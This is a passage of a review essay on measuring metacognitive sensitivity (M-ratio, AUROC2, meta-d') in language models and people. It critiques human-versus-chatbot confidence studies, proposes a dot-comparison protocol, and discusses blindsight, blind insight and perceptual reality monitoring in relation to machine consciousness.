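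The four models rank in exactly the same order by gain as by metacognitive information. (One sentence in the third version still names Mistral as the model that benefits most, which contradicts the corrected ranking.) This match is partly to be expected, because both numbers summarise how accuracy changes with the same confidence score, so a model that scores high on one will tend to score high on the other.

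Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy affect the gain less because it compares each model with itself, but a model that is already accurate has less to gain. With perfect ranking, the base model could have gained 47.8 points, the Instruct model 41.6 and Gemma-2 37.3. They achieved about 55%, 59% and 47% of these maximums, which puts the Instruct model ahead of the base model. The Instruct model also has the highest accuracy in the table's third column, 82.8%, so a user who wants the fewest errors among accepted answers would choose it from these three.

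The table below shows which measures suit which tasks and purposes. For free-form answers, no measure here has an equivalent of dividing by d', so the most informative report gives AUROC2 or metacognitive information alongside accuracy and includes a human check of the marking for each model.

| Task or purpose | Suitable measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice task with items of similar difficulty | M-ratio, reported with d' | Needs many trials, and some dependence on d' remains |
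| Multiple choice with three or more options | AUROC2 or normalised metacognitive information, reported with accuracy | Both vary with accuracy and the number of options |
| Multiple choice converted to two-choice items | M-ratio or DMC | Describes only the converted items |
| Free-form answers | AUROC2 or normalised metacognitive information, reported with accuracy | Marking errors can create or hide differences |
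| Comparing two confidence scores for the same answers | AUROC2 | Ignores how many errors the model makes |
| Choosing a system that can abstain | AUGRC, or accuracy at the share of questions it will answer | Rewards better answers as well as better monitoring |

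## Comparing human and machine monitoring

A person's AUROC2 or M-ratio may not be comparable to a language model's, even if they answer the same questions, rate their confidence on the same scale and are scored with the same program. Both measures depend on features of the test as well as on self-monitoring.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

| What the comparison needs | What a violation does |
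|---|---|
| The same items | A gap between the observers may come from a gap between the tests |
| The same answer options and confidence scale | More options leave fewer lucky guesses, which raises AUROC2, and a coarser scale creates ties, which lower it |
| Similar d' | The better performer gets a higher AUROC2 even if both monitor themselves perfectly |
| Items of one difficulty | Confidence that only separates easy items from hard ones passes for self-monitoring and can push the M-ratio above 1 |
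| A separate analysis of each observer | Pooling compares one person's ratings with another's, so personal habits with the scale look like poor monitoring |
| Enough errors and enough correct answers | A handful of responses decides the result |

Some of these conditions conflict. One observer is usually better at the task, so giving both the same items tends to produce different d' values. Difficulty also depends on who is answering. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and four chatbots the same trivia questions and found almost no relation between the questions people got right and the ones each chatbot got right (correlations of 0.05 to 0.21). Questions that people find equally hard could therefore vary in difficulty for a model, so researchers have to check difficulty in each observer's results.

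The comparison should match the kind of confidence score as well as the scale. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, liken scores that a researcher infers, such as token probabilities, to the behavior of rats, which wait longer for a food reward after decisions they are surer of. Token probabilities generally track accuracy better than stated confidence does. Comparing them with human ratings would favor the machine, because only the human scores would be subject to errors introduced by reporting confidence.

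Comparing overconfidence also requires matched performance. People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, so the observer who finds a task harder will tend to look more overconfident. Incentives matter too because, as Steyvers and Peters point out, apparent over- or underconfidence can be the best policy when some mistakes have worse consequences than others. An experimenter can pay people for correct answers but can only tell a model about the stakes, so both should at least receive the same instructions.

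### Five contests between people and chatbots

Cash and colleagues ran five studies between late 2023 and March 2025 that compared free versions of chatbots with people recruited online. The chatbots are several generations old, but the studies are still useful because they report enough detail to check most of the conditions above.

Three of the tasks offered two choices. In the first, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, about 15 each, while ChatGPT and Bard (later renamed Gemini) made their predictions once a week. In the second, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions about whether a quantity was more or less than a given number. In the third, another 110 people answered 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, based on data that nobody could look up. Each chatbot played each of the two trivia games 100 times.

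The last column of the table gives the AUROC2 of an unbiased ideal observer with the same accuracy, calculated from the formula for two-choice tasks. The observed values are based on all the answers from each group, pooled together.

| Task | Observer | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Ideal AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Football | ChatGPT | 66% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Football | Bard | 57% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
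| Trivia | People | 52% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT | 63% | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Trivia | Gemini | 45% | 0.62 | – |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet | 73% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku | 60% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| University | People | 52% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| University | ChatGPT | 54% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| University | Gemini | 56% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| University | Claude Sonnet | 64% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| University | Claude Haiku | 47% | 0.54 | – |

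On the trivia questions, Sonnet's AUROC2 was well above people's, which Cash and colleagues count as a win for the model. But people's answers were barely more accurate than chance, so even perfect self-monitoring would have given them an AUROC2 of only about 0.52. The result shows that Sonnet's confidence was more useful on these questions, but it is no evidence that people are worse at judging what they know.

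On the university questions, Sonnet and people had the same AUROC2, which the study counts as a tie. Sonnet answered 64% of these questions correctly, and at that accuracy it could have reached an AUROC2 of about 0.62. People were again close to chance, so their confidence had little room to separate correct answers from wrong ones. After correcting for performance, Sonnet's monitoring is poor and people's cannot be assessed.

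The ideal values are only rough guides because they assume that all the questions were equally hard, and Gemini's trivia result shows that they weren't. An observer in the signal detection model would never score below chance, but Gemini's accuracy was below 50%, so it must have been systematically wrong on some questions. Its AUROC2 was still 0.62, presumably because its confidence separated the questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong.

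Running a chatbot through the same questions 100 times also adds less information than it seems to. Gemini's trivia score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.06 questions. If each of the 22 answers had independently had a 45% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would have been about 2.3. Gemini must have given mostly the same answers each time, so its 2,200 answers are closer to 22 answers copied many times. The published 95% interval for its AUROC2, from 0.59 to 0.64, is therefore far too narrow as an estimate for trivia questions in general. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that repeated conversations are not independent the way different people are.

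### Pooled and individual results

When people's football predictions are pooled to calculate AUROC2, about 99.8% of the pairs match one person's correct prediction with another person's wrong one. These pairs add noise if one person calls a likely win 60% and another calls it 90%, even when both rank their own predictions well. Cash and colleagues therefore also calculated AUROC2 separately for each person and each chatbot run, then averaged the results. The football averages were 0.62 for people, 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.62 for Bard.

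These averages may reflect small samples rather than better monitoring. Someone who makes 15 predictions and gets 9 right provides only 54 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. If their confidence carried no information, their AUROC2 would still vary by chance around 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.14 to 0.16 depending on the number of ties. The standard deviation across the 502 people was 0.11, less than chance alone should produce.

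A default setting in pROC, the software package the team used, could explain this. The setting uses the data to decide whether correct or wrong answers should have the higher scores, which flips most values below 0.5 above it, so that 0.4 becomes 0.6. Uninformative confidence in 15 predictions would then give an average of about 0.62, which is what people and both chatbots got. The Oscars study also fits this explanation, since nine predictions per person would give about 0.67 by chance and people averaged 0.68. The trivia study fits less well, since people averaged 0.55 and the explanation predicts up to 0.60. Anyone repeating such an analysis should fix the direction in advance and give each person far more trials.

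Cash and colleagues report 14 comparisons between chatbots and humans, each analyzed with two ways of averaging. Of the 28 results, the chatbots won 10, tied 14 and lost 4. Most of the comparisons didn't match the chatbots and humans on accuracy.

### When accuracy happened to match

The fairest of the five studies used a drawing game like Pictionary. Five amateur artists sketched a list of words, with 20 seconds per sketch. Each of 164 people then tried to identify 20 sketches by one artist and rated their confidence in every guess from 0% to 100%. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times.

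People identified 12.4 sketches on average and ChatGPT identified 12.5. The same words were also hard for both, with a correlation of 0.87 between their success rates. Accuracy and the mix of difficulty were therefore nearly matched, though by luck. Pooled AUROC2 was 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The averages of individual values were 0.83 and 0.77, which favors people (p = 0.01). Flipping low values matters little here because few true values would be near 0.5. On this evidence, people monitored their guesses at least as well as ChatGPT-4 did, and perhaps slightly better.

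The sketches still varied in difficulty, so both values partly reflect the ability to tell a clear drawing from a poor one. The people also had only 15 seconds per sketch, a limit with no obvious equivalent for a chatbot.

Gemini's pooled AUROC2 of 0.74, with an interval from 0.62 to 0.85, is based on only about 28 correct sketch identifications in 600 guesses. Eleven of its 30 runs had no correct guesses, so AUROC2 could not be calculated for them individually. The other 19 runs averaged 0.83, which equals the human average, but they contained very few correct guesses.

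After the game, Gemini estimated that it had identified 14.4 sketches. ChatGPT's estimate of its score rose from 13.2 before the game to 16.1 afterwards, while people's estimates became more accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from cues such as how easily an answer came to mind, which they think chatbots lack. The later studies only partly support this. Both Claude models' estimates improved after the trivia game, while people's did not. These overall estimates concern calibration, not metacognitive sensitivity.

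In the Oscars study, 106 people and 15 runs of each chatbot chose among five nominees in nine categories. ChatGPT had the higher AUROC2 (0.75 against 0.58) but was also right more often (58% against 41%). All the predictions concerned the same nine outcomes, so one surprising winner could have changed the comparison.

Steyvers and Peters cite the five studies as evidence that people and models can reach similar metacognitive sensitivity, but add that the studies did not control for accuracy. The table supports this caveat more than the claim of similarity.

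### Two people and five models

Pavlović, Krstić and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI as a metacognitive agent*, conclude that language models outperformed humans on every metacognitive measure in a coaching exam. Two people took the exam, along with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each of 20 situations, they chose the best and worst of several responses and rated their confidence in both choices. A human expert wrote the questions with GPT-4, one of the models tested.

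People and models both chose every "best" response correctly. Because neither group made errors, the false-alarm rate is undefined, and so is metacognitive sensitivity. Pavlović and colleagues nevertheless report a sensitivity of 1.00 for people and 0.98 for the models, apparently by counting the missing false-alarm rate as zero. Even if these values were valid, people would score higher than the models.

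The "worst" responses did produce errors, with people getting 30% right and the models 40%. Sensitivity, defined here as the high-confidence hit rate minus the high-confidence false-alarm rate, was −0.04 for people and 0.03 for the models. Both values are close to zero, and two people with 20 answers each are too few to establish a difference of 0.07. The reported overconfidence of 74 points for people also can't be right, because with 30% accuracy it would mean an average confidence of 104%. The study didn't control for performance and had too few observers and errors to support its conclusion.

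### Networks as models of human confidence

Research on vision uses neural networks to explain human confidence instead of competing with it. Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, trained deep networks to classify images and to estimate the probability that their own classification was correct. The networks reproduced several ways in which people's confidence departs from their accuracy. For example, people overweight evidence for the answer they chose and underweight evidence against it. Webb and colleagues argue that this strategy is sensible given the variation in natural images, even though it looks like a mistake in a laboratory task.

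*The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making* (Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024) introduces a network that processes an image repeatedly, with random variation each time, and adds up the evidence until one answer reaches a threshold. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer to the same image after the same amount of computation. RTNet's accuracy, response time and confidence for individual images correlated with those of 60 people who identified digits. These correlations show that the network and people find the same images difficult, but not whose confidence is more informative at a given d'.

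### One M-ratio, several causes

Even a fair comparison would not explain why two observers have the same M-ratio. Fleming and Lau describe a ratio of 0.7 as a 30% loss of sensory evidence between the decision and the confidence rating, but the cause of that loss cannot be determined from the ratio alone.

For people, researchers usually model the loss as noise. The decision depends on the evidence x, and the rating depends on

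r = x + e

where e is random and changes every time. This is the kind of noise in Maniscalco and Lau's simulation, where it cut meta-d' to about half of d'.

A deterministic network has no such noise, but it can produce the same table of counts. Suppose its rating depends on

r = x + g

where g comes from a feature of the item that has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct, such as the brightness of an image or the length of a sentence. If g varies across items in the same way as e varies across trials, meta-d' will fall by the same amount. The person's rating is unreliable, while the network's reliably measures the wrong quantity. A researcher can tell these apart by presenting some items twice. The person's rating will change and the network's will not.

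The same ambiguity exists within people. Fleming and Lau note that meta-d' cannot distinguish noisy evidence from confidence criteria that shift from trial to trial. They describe an alternative, the stochastic detection and retrieval model, which draws two correlated samples of evidence for each item, one for the response and one for the rating. It treats shifting criteria as a separate source of error, so it can separate causes that meta-d' combines, but its results are harder to interpret. If Webb and colleagues are right, people also assess a somewhat different quantity from the one the experimenter has in mind, so some of their apparent noise may be systematic.

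A language model can also lose information when it turns an internal quantity into a written number. This lowers the M-ratio only if it changes the order in which the answers are ranked by confidence, for instance because the model picks the digits of the rating partly at random. Exaggeration alone doesn't lower the ratio, because it preserves that order. Fitting meta-d' twice to the same answers, once with the written ratings and once with token probabilities, would help locate the loss. If the ratio is near 1 for the token probabilities and much lower for the written ratings, the model lost the information while reporting it.

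Meta-d'/d' ratios above 1 also have several causes. One is further processing between the answer and the confidence rating, as when a person keeps thinking or a language model writes out its reasoning. Comparing a model that does this with a person who has to rate immediately would confound extra processing time with better monitoring.

Reasoning before the answer is different because it can improve the answer as well as the rating. It may reduce the ratio if the answer improves more than the rating. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessment less accurate. Those experiments used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the effect may not be general.

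The way a model picks its answers can also raise the ratio of meta-d' to d'. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.8 on every question, and that answer is right 80% of the time. If the model always chooses the likelier answer, all its confidence scores are 0.8 and AUROC2 is 0.5. If it instead picks at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots often do, and the researcher uses the probability of the chosen answer as its confidence, some scores are 0.8 and others are 0.2. The answers scored 0.8 are right more often, so AUROC2 rises to about 0.72.

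| Answer chosen | Confidence | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier one (80 questions) | 0.8 | 64 | 16 |
| Less likely one (20 questions) | 0.2 | 4 | 16 |

Accuracy drops to 68% and AUROC2 rises to 0.72. With no bias towards either answer, d' is about 0.94 and meta-d' is about 3.0, so the M-ratio is above 3. The model has no more information than before, but it makes some avoidable errors that can be identified from its probabilities. The closest human equivalent is a person whose finger slips when answering and who notices immediately.

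### Typical human values

In the Confidence Database sample that Guggenmos analyzed, the median M-ratio was about 0.8 among people who had done at least 400 trials. GPT-5's ratios of 0.83 to 0.87 on sentence tasks are close to this, but they aren't directly comparable, because the people did other tasks and the variation in difficulty among the sentences may have raised GPT-5's ratios. Individual ratios are also unreliable when d' is small. As Fleming and Lau note, they can become extreme, and a person near chance might get −2 or 5.

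A human benchmark from one task can stand in for another only if metacognitive ability is general. Most early studies that measured the same people on memory and perception found no significant correlation. They tested only 23 to 52 people, however, and often gave the two tasks different formats. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 young adults on four two-choice tasks with the same confidence scale:

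- remembering which word had been paired with another
- answering general-knowledge questions
- adding the numbers in a short sequence while keeping track of its letters
- judging which of two circles contained more dots

They fitted the M-ratios for all four tasks in one hierarchical model that also estimated the correlations between tasks. Five of the six correlations were significant, including some between tasks on which performance itself was unrelated. This is good evidence for a shared component, but its size is less clear. Each person did only 40 trials per task, which makes individual estimates very imprecise, and the team replaced their preregistered measure, AUROC2, with the M-ratio because performance differed between tasks and people. Brain injuries suggest that some of the ability is specific to the type of task, since damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex can impair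 metacognition for perception and leave metacognition for memory intact.

According to Steyvers and Peters, nobody has yet comprehensively tested how general language models' metacognition is. When a model is fine-tuned to give better confidence ratings, the improvement partly carries over to new subjects and question formats, but not to a different kind of judgment, such as choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly.

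Training affects human and machine confidence differently. Feedback can improve people's calibration, but Steyvers and Peters find no evidence that it improves how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In language models, fine-tuning can improve both. A model's M-ratio therefore applies only to the version tested, and a later version could have a quite different value.

Human and machine monitoring may share some mechanisms. One theory holds that people feel confident when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other, and researchers often estimate a language model's confidence by sampling several answers and measuring their agreement. In the model's case, however, the researcher compares the answers. Many psychologists also think that people form a separate, second-order evaluation of their own decisions. Steyvers and Peters suggest that language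 models may not do this unless prompted to.

### A protocol for one perceptual task

The dot-comparison task suits a direct test because the experimenter controls the difficulty, and both people and language models that accept images can do it. The following design would meet the conditions above with about 40 people and one or more models.

1. **Make the images.** Each shows two circles, one with 50 dots and the other with more. The larger number appears equally often on the left and right. Dot sizes vary so that the total dark area doesn't give away the answer.

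2. **Set two difficulty levels.** In a pilot, find the difference in dots at which people are right about 80% of the time, and the difference at which the model is. Without bias, 80% corresponds to a d' of about 1.7. Make 600 images at each level and show all 1,200 to every observer. The main comparison uses each observer's own 80% level, which matches d'. The second uses the same images for both, and is informative only if neither observer is near chance or near perfect.

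3. **Collect the answer and the rating together.** Observers choose one of eight responses, from "left, very sure" to "right, very sure", with four confidence levels on each side. A single response leaves no time for further evidence to affect only the rating. People see each image for 700 milliseconds. The model gets each image in a new conversation, with the same instructions, no written reasoning and its random sampling turned off.

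4. **Repeat 100 of the images.** Mix the copies in among the other trials and leave them out of the main fit. They show whether the same image gets the same rating twice.

5. **Add a delayed condition.** On a new set of 600 images at each observer's 80% level, people answer, wait two seconds and then rate. The model answers, reasons in writing and then rates. If the M-ratio rises, the extra processing supplied information that the first answer lacked.

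6. **Fit each observer separately.** Use the same program for people and models, and report d', the criterion, meta-d', the M-ratio and AUROC2 with intervals. At 80% accuracy, 600 trials give about 120 errors, and the interval for one observer's M-ratio will extend roughly 0.2 to each side. For the model, repeat the fit with token probabilities as the confidence score.

7. **Check for hidden differences in difficulty.** Divide the images by features such as total dot area or how tightly the dots cluster, and see whether either observer's accuracy changes. If it does, fit meta-d' within groups of images on which that observer's accuracy is similar.

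8. **Treat the model as one observer.** Compare its M-ratio with the spread of the 40 individual human values, not only with their average. Running the same model 40 times would not produce 40 observers, but testing several independently trained models would show how much machines differ from one another.

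## What these scores show about metacognition and consciousness

Consciousness researchers took up type-2 measures largely because of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can answer questions about what appears there far more accurately than chance. If their confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, one explanation is that they have no visual experience to base it on. With machine confidence scores, the question is instead whether a high AUROC2 is evidence that a system monitors its own states.

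### Accurate answers about unseen stimuli

*Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes what may be the first experimental study of blindsight, which Weiskrantz and colleagues published in 1974 with a patient known as DB. When DB moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, his gaze matched its position only weakly, but when he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

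The most studied patient, GY, lost almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight, and reports being blind on his right side. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc in one of two short intervals and asked him which interval it was. At one location he was right on 98% of trials and reported awareness on 65%, so on at least 33% of trials he was right without reporting any awareness.

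Persaud, McLeod and Cowey added a type-2 task in 2007. GY said whether a stimulus was present in his blind field and then bet 1 or 2 units of money on his answer. He was right 70% of the time but placed the better bet only 48% of the time. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, explains that money gives people a reason to reveal what they know, and that betting avoids ambiguous words such as "aware".

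However, the bets don't clearly measure insight into single answers. At 70% accuracy, a bet of 1 earns 0.4 on average and a bet of 2 earns 0.8, so GY should always have bet high, even with no idea which answers were right. Schurger and Sher suggested that people bet low because they dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Clifford and colleagues showed that a signal detection model could reproduce GY's results using the same sensory evidence for both the answer and the bet. Persaud replied that GY then used this evidence profitably when answering but not when betting, which is hard to explain unless he lacked awareness, but a cautious betting criterion would also explain it.

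A later experiment by Persaud and others (2011) is harder to dismiss. They showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. Michel and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he bet high equally often on both sides, but his bets tracked his accuracy less well on the blind side. Neither a difference in accuracy nor a greater fear of losing can explain that gap. GY seems to have known that he was doing well overall without knowing which answers were correct.

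### Cautious answers or missing experience

*The nature of blindsight* (2022) divides explanations of blindsight into those that treat it as perception without consciousness and those that treat it as degraded vision. Phillips (2021) defends the second view in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. He argues that patients have weak, unusual visual experiences but set such a strict criterion for "seeing" that they rarely report them.

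Suppose a patient has a d' of 2 for detecting a flash and a criterion of c = 2, far above the midpoint. The patient will report the flash on Φ(1 − 2) = 16% of the trials that contain one, and almost never on the others. If the experimenter instead asks which of two intervals contained the flash, the patient only has to compare the evidence from the two intervals, without applying a criterion for "seeing". With the same d', the patient will choose correctly on Φ(2/√2) = 92% of trials. A patient can therefore deny seeing most of the flashes yet pick the right interval for nearly all of them, using a single visual signal for both tasks.

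GY's criterion was this strict. In *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), Azzopardi and Cowey compared his yes-or-no answers with his forced choices. According to Phillips, his criterion, c, was about 2 for the yes-or-no answers and about 0 for the forced choices. For moving stimuli, this difference was enough to explain the results, because sensitivity was the same in both tasks after the standard correction.

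A cautious criterion was not enough to explain GY's results for static stimuli, because his sensitivity was higher when he chose between intervals than when he answered yes or no. Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that his criterion might shift from trial to trial. If the example patient's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, the d' calculated from his yes-or-no answers would fall from 2 to 1.41, but he would still choose the correct interval 92% of the time. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, also found different sensitivities in the two tasks after V1 damage. They note that GY's caution disappeared when experimenters told him to guess whenever he was unsure.

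The wording of the instructions also affected GY's responses. He hardly responded to stimuli in his blind field when Stoerig and Barth asked him to press a button if he saw something, but he responded across large parts of it when they asked him to press if he was aware of something. Phillips interprets this as a change of criterion. Michel and Lau reply that awareness of "something" can't explain how a patient distinguishes particular features, and that this awareness might come from a learned link between a stimulus and the eye movements it triggers.

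Part of the dispute is over why anyone would use different criteria for the two sides of the visual field. Phillips answers that the experiences differ in kind. He compares this to an experiment by Lau and Passingham in which healthy people identified a shape that was then masked by a second shape. They were equally accurate with delays of 33 and 104 milliseconds but reported seeing the target less often at the shorter delay. Other researchers pointed out that the target and mask blend into one object at 33 milliseconds and look separate at 104, so people could identify the target at the shorter delay without seeing it as a distinct object. Michel and Lau object that healthy observers aren't very flexible in setting different criteria for different locations. They also think it ad hoc to assume that GY has a less "visual" experience wherever he denies awareness.

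Type-2 measures can help rule out a strict criterion as the explanation for bets that track accuracy poorly. Such a criterion makes high confidence rare, but by itself it doesn't lower meta-d'. Phillips lists other possible causes, including information that fades after the decision and confidence criteria that vary. The M-ratio can't distinguish these causes from a lack of experience.

Fleming and Lau also caution against treating metacognitive sensitivity as the sign of awareness. A person who vividly hallucinates a target will be highly confident and wrong, so their metacognitive sensitivity will be low although they are certainly having an experience. In "type 2 blindsight", patients deny any visual experience but have a hunch that something is there, which can make their confidence track accuracy. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer to use the overall level of confidence or reported visibility,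 with d' matched, as the sign of awareness. They treat metacognitive sensitivity as a background check on how far one can trust the reports.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy at chance

In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) report a result that looks like blindsight in reverse. They combined eight experiments in which a total of 450 students memorized strings of letters and then learned that the strings followed hidden rules. The students judged whether new strings followed the same rules and rated their confidence.

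Scott and colleagues selected people whose d' was zero or below on the first 75% of trials, to find those who had learned nothing usable. They analyzed only the remaining trials, because selecting and testing on the same trials would have picked out people who had merely been unlucky. The 33 people selected still performed at chance (d' = −0.06), yet their confidence tracked their accuracy. Their type-2 d' was 0.23 (p = 0.028), and their average meta-d' was 1.10.

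Under signal detection theory, AUROC2 must be 0.5 when d' is 0. The evidence for valid and invalid strings then follows the same bell curve, so among all the "valid" responses, the correct and incorrect ones have the same distribution of evidence. Any confidence criterion will therefore let through equal shares of both.

The effect came from the guesses, which the selected people got right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for judgments they had some confidence in. Scott and colleagues suggest that an implicit monitoring process may have detected errors and lowered confidence, using information that the original judgment lacked. They rule out slips of the finger because, if people had noticed pressing the wrong key, their confident judgments would also have been more accurate than chance. Simulations with unequal curve widths produced a type-2 d' as large as 0.23 only 1% of the time.

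A simpler possible explanation is that some items are misleading. Suppose a person answers 50 strings confidently and gets 60% right, and is unsure about 50 others that resemble the wrong pattern, getting 40% right. Overall accuracy is 50% and AUROC2 is 0.60, although the person's confidence only separates two kinds of string. Gemini's trivia answers in the study by Cash and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Scott and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't match their percentages exactly. But if some strings are misleading, the assumption that all strings are alike is false, and confidence could predict accuracy even if nobody detects their own errors.

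The evidence is also limited. Each person contributed only 15 or 16 trials to the analysis, far too few for a reliable individual meta-d'. The researchers first tried selecting people using half of the trials, but those people performed above chance on the other half. The result is interesting enough to replicate with many more trials per person, ideally with repeated strings to reveal any that systematically mislead people.

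### Monitoring whether a perception is real

Hakwan Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory, set out in *Consciousness, Metacognition, & Perceptual Reality Monitoring* (2019), describes a more specific kind of monitoring than detecting wrong answers. Activity in the visual system can come from an object in view, from imagination or from random noise. The theory proposes that a monitor elsewhere in the brain assesses the origin of this first-order activity. On this account, a person consciously perceives something when the monitor classifies the activity as a reliable reflection of the world at that moment. If the monitor classifies the activity as noise, the person experiences nothing, and if it classifies it as self-generated, the person experiences it as imagery.

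Michel and Lau illustrate the need for such a judgment with neurons that respond to elephants. These neurons occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people don't have faint elephant experiences all day. Michel and Lau propose that the activity must pass a perceptual criterion before it produces an experience. This criterion is separate from the response criterion, which a person can change when the experimenter offers a reward for saying "no".

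A monitor that uses a perceptual criterion to separate signals from noise would explain blindsight if V1 damage weakened the visual signals without moving the criterion. The monitor would classify real signals as noise, but they could still guide a forced choice. Fleming also thinks it plausible that a single disruption to higher-order representations, which represent the brain's own states, causes blindsight patients to lose both metacognition and visual experience. Phillips thinks the extra criterion is unnecessary because a response criterion and a weak signal already explain the reports. Michel and Lau accept that reports alone can't show which criterion has moved.

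The theory has also entered the debate about machine consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. The one closest to Lau's theory is "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". A related indicator requires a strong tendency to update beliefs according to the monitor's output. The 2025 follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, also derives indicators from theories and uses them to adjust the estimated probability that a system is conscious. Neither paper treats a single indicator as proof of consciousness.

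### Real or imagined gratings

Deciding whether something is real or imagined is a type-1 task, like OOD detection. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) asked people to imagine tilted stripes while looking at visual noise. On the last trial, a faint real pattern faded in for some of them without warning, and everyone then judged whether a pattern had really been there. Each person made this judgment only once, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for them.

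People were more likely to report a real pattern when they had been imagining stripes with the same tilt. Vivid imagery also made them more likely to report one when the screen contained only noise. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain combines imagined and perceived signals, and judges the result real if it is strong enough:

strength from the eyes + strength from imagination > reality threshold

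Suppose the evidence averages 0 when no pattern is present and 1 when a faint pattern is present, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The reality threshold is 1.5. If imagery adds 0.7 to the evidence, the rates of "real" responses change as follows.

| | Pattern shown | No pattern shown | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagery | 31% | 7% | 1 |
| Matching imagery | 58% | 21% | 1 |

In this example, imagery makes people more likely to call something real, but no better at telling whether it is. The effect is the same as lowering the type-1 criterion.

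For *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people. Participants were more likely to judge a pattern real when activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, was stronger, whether or not a pattern was present. The anterior insula was also more active when they judged a pattern real. These findings are consistent with a mechanism that monitors the strength of visual activity, but a correlation can't show that the insula makes the decision, let alone that its decision produces the experience.

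### Which measure fits the theory

The scores used for machines and people bear on Lau's theory in different ways.

| Measure | What it separates or records | Relation to perceptual reality monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OOD AUROC | Inputs like the training data from inputs unlike it | Also a judgment about source, but based on familiarity |
| AUROC for real against imagined | Activity caused by a stimulus from self-generated activity or noise | Tests the monitor's proposed job directly |
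| AUROC2 or meta-d' | The system's correct responses from its errors | Tests knowledge of accuracy, which may depend on other information |
| Average confidence or visibility at equal d' | The overall tendency to report high confidence or seeing | Closest to the reports that Lau uses as signs of awareness |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has the right form because it separates two classes, but those classes are familiar and unfamiliar rather than real and imagined. A system with a high OOD AUROC could still classify a person's first sight of a platypus as imagined because it is unfamiliar, and a daydream about the family dog as real because it is familiar.

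AUROC2 also doesn't always reflect how well reality monitoring works. Someone looking at a blurred letter may be certain that a letter is there but have no idea whether it is an E or an F. Their confidence in the answer "E" should be low even though the monitor has correctly classified the perception as real.

A closer test for a machine would use a network that can generate its own internal activity for an object. Researchers would record this activity, the activity caused by an image of the same object, and the activity caused by noise injected into the network. They could then test whether a score available to the network separates the activity caused by the image from the other two kinds. Using the same objects throughout would keep the score from separating them by how familiar the objects are.

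### From a confidence score to a monitor

A good type-2 score doesn't require a separate monitoring mechanism. In the standard model of Barrett and colleagues, the choice and the confidence rating use the same evidence, so meta-d' equals d' by construction. An observer with no separate monitor should therefore have an M-ratio of 1.

A softmax classifier works in much the same way, because its largest probability both determines the label and serves as the confidence score. The score is useful for catching errors, but a high AUROC2 doesn't show that one part of the network is checking another. A more elaborate score, such as an energy probe, doesn't show this either, since in standard networks it mostly reproduces the softmax score.

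Even an M-ratio other than 1 doesn't show that a system has a separate monitoring mechanism, because such a ratio has several possible causes. To test for such a mechanism, researchers have to intervene on the system and see whether confidence changes while the answers stay the same.

Lapate and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex in people. AUROC2 and meta-d' for judging the orientation of barely visible faces were lower than with stimulation of a control site, while d' did not change reliably. This is some evidence that metacognition and task performance depend on partly different processes. But the fall in meta-d' minus d', which accounts for task performance, was not significant (p = 0.094), and metacognition of facial expressions was unaffected. Among earlier stimulation experiments, one found impaired metacognition, an attempted replication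 did not, and a third, which targeted a region farther forward, found an improvement.

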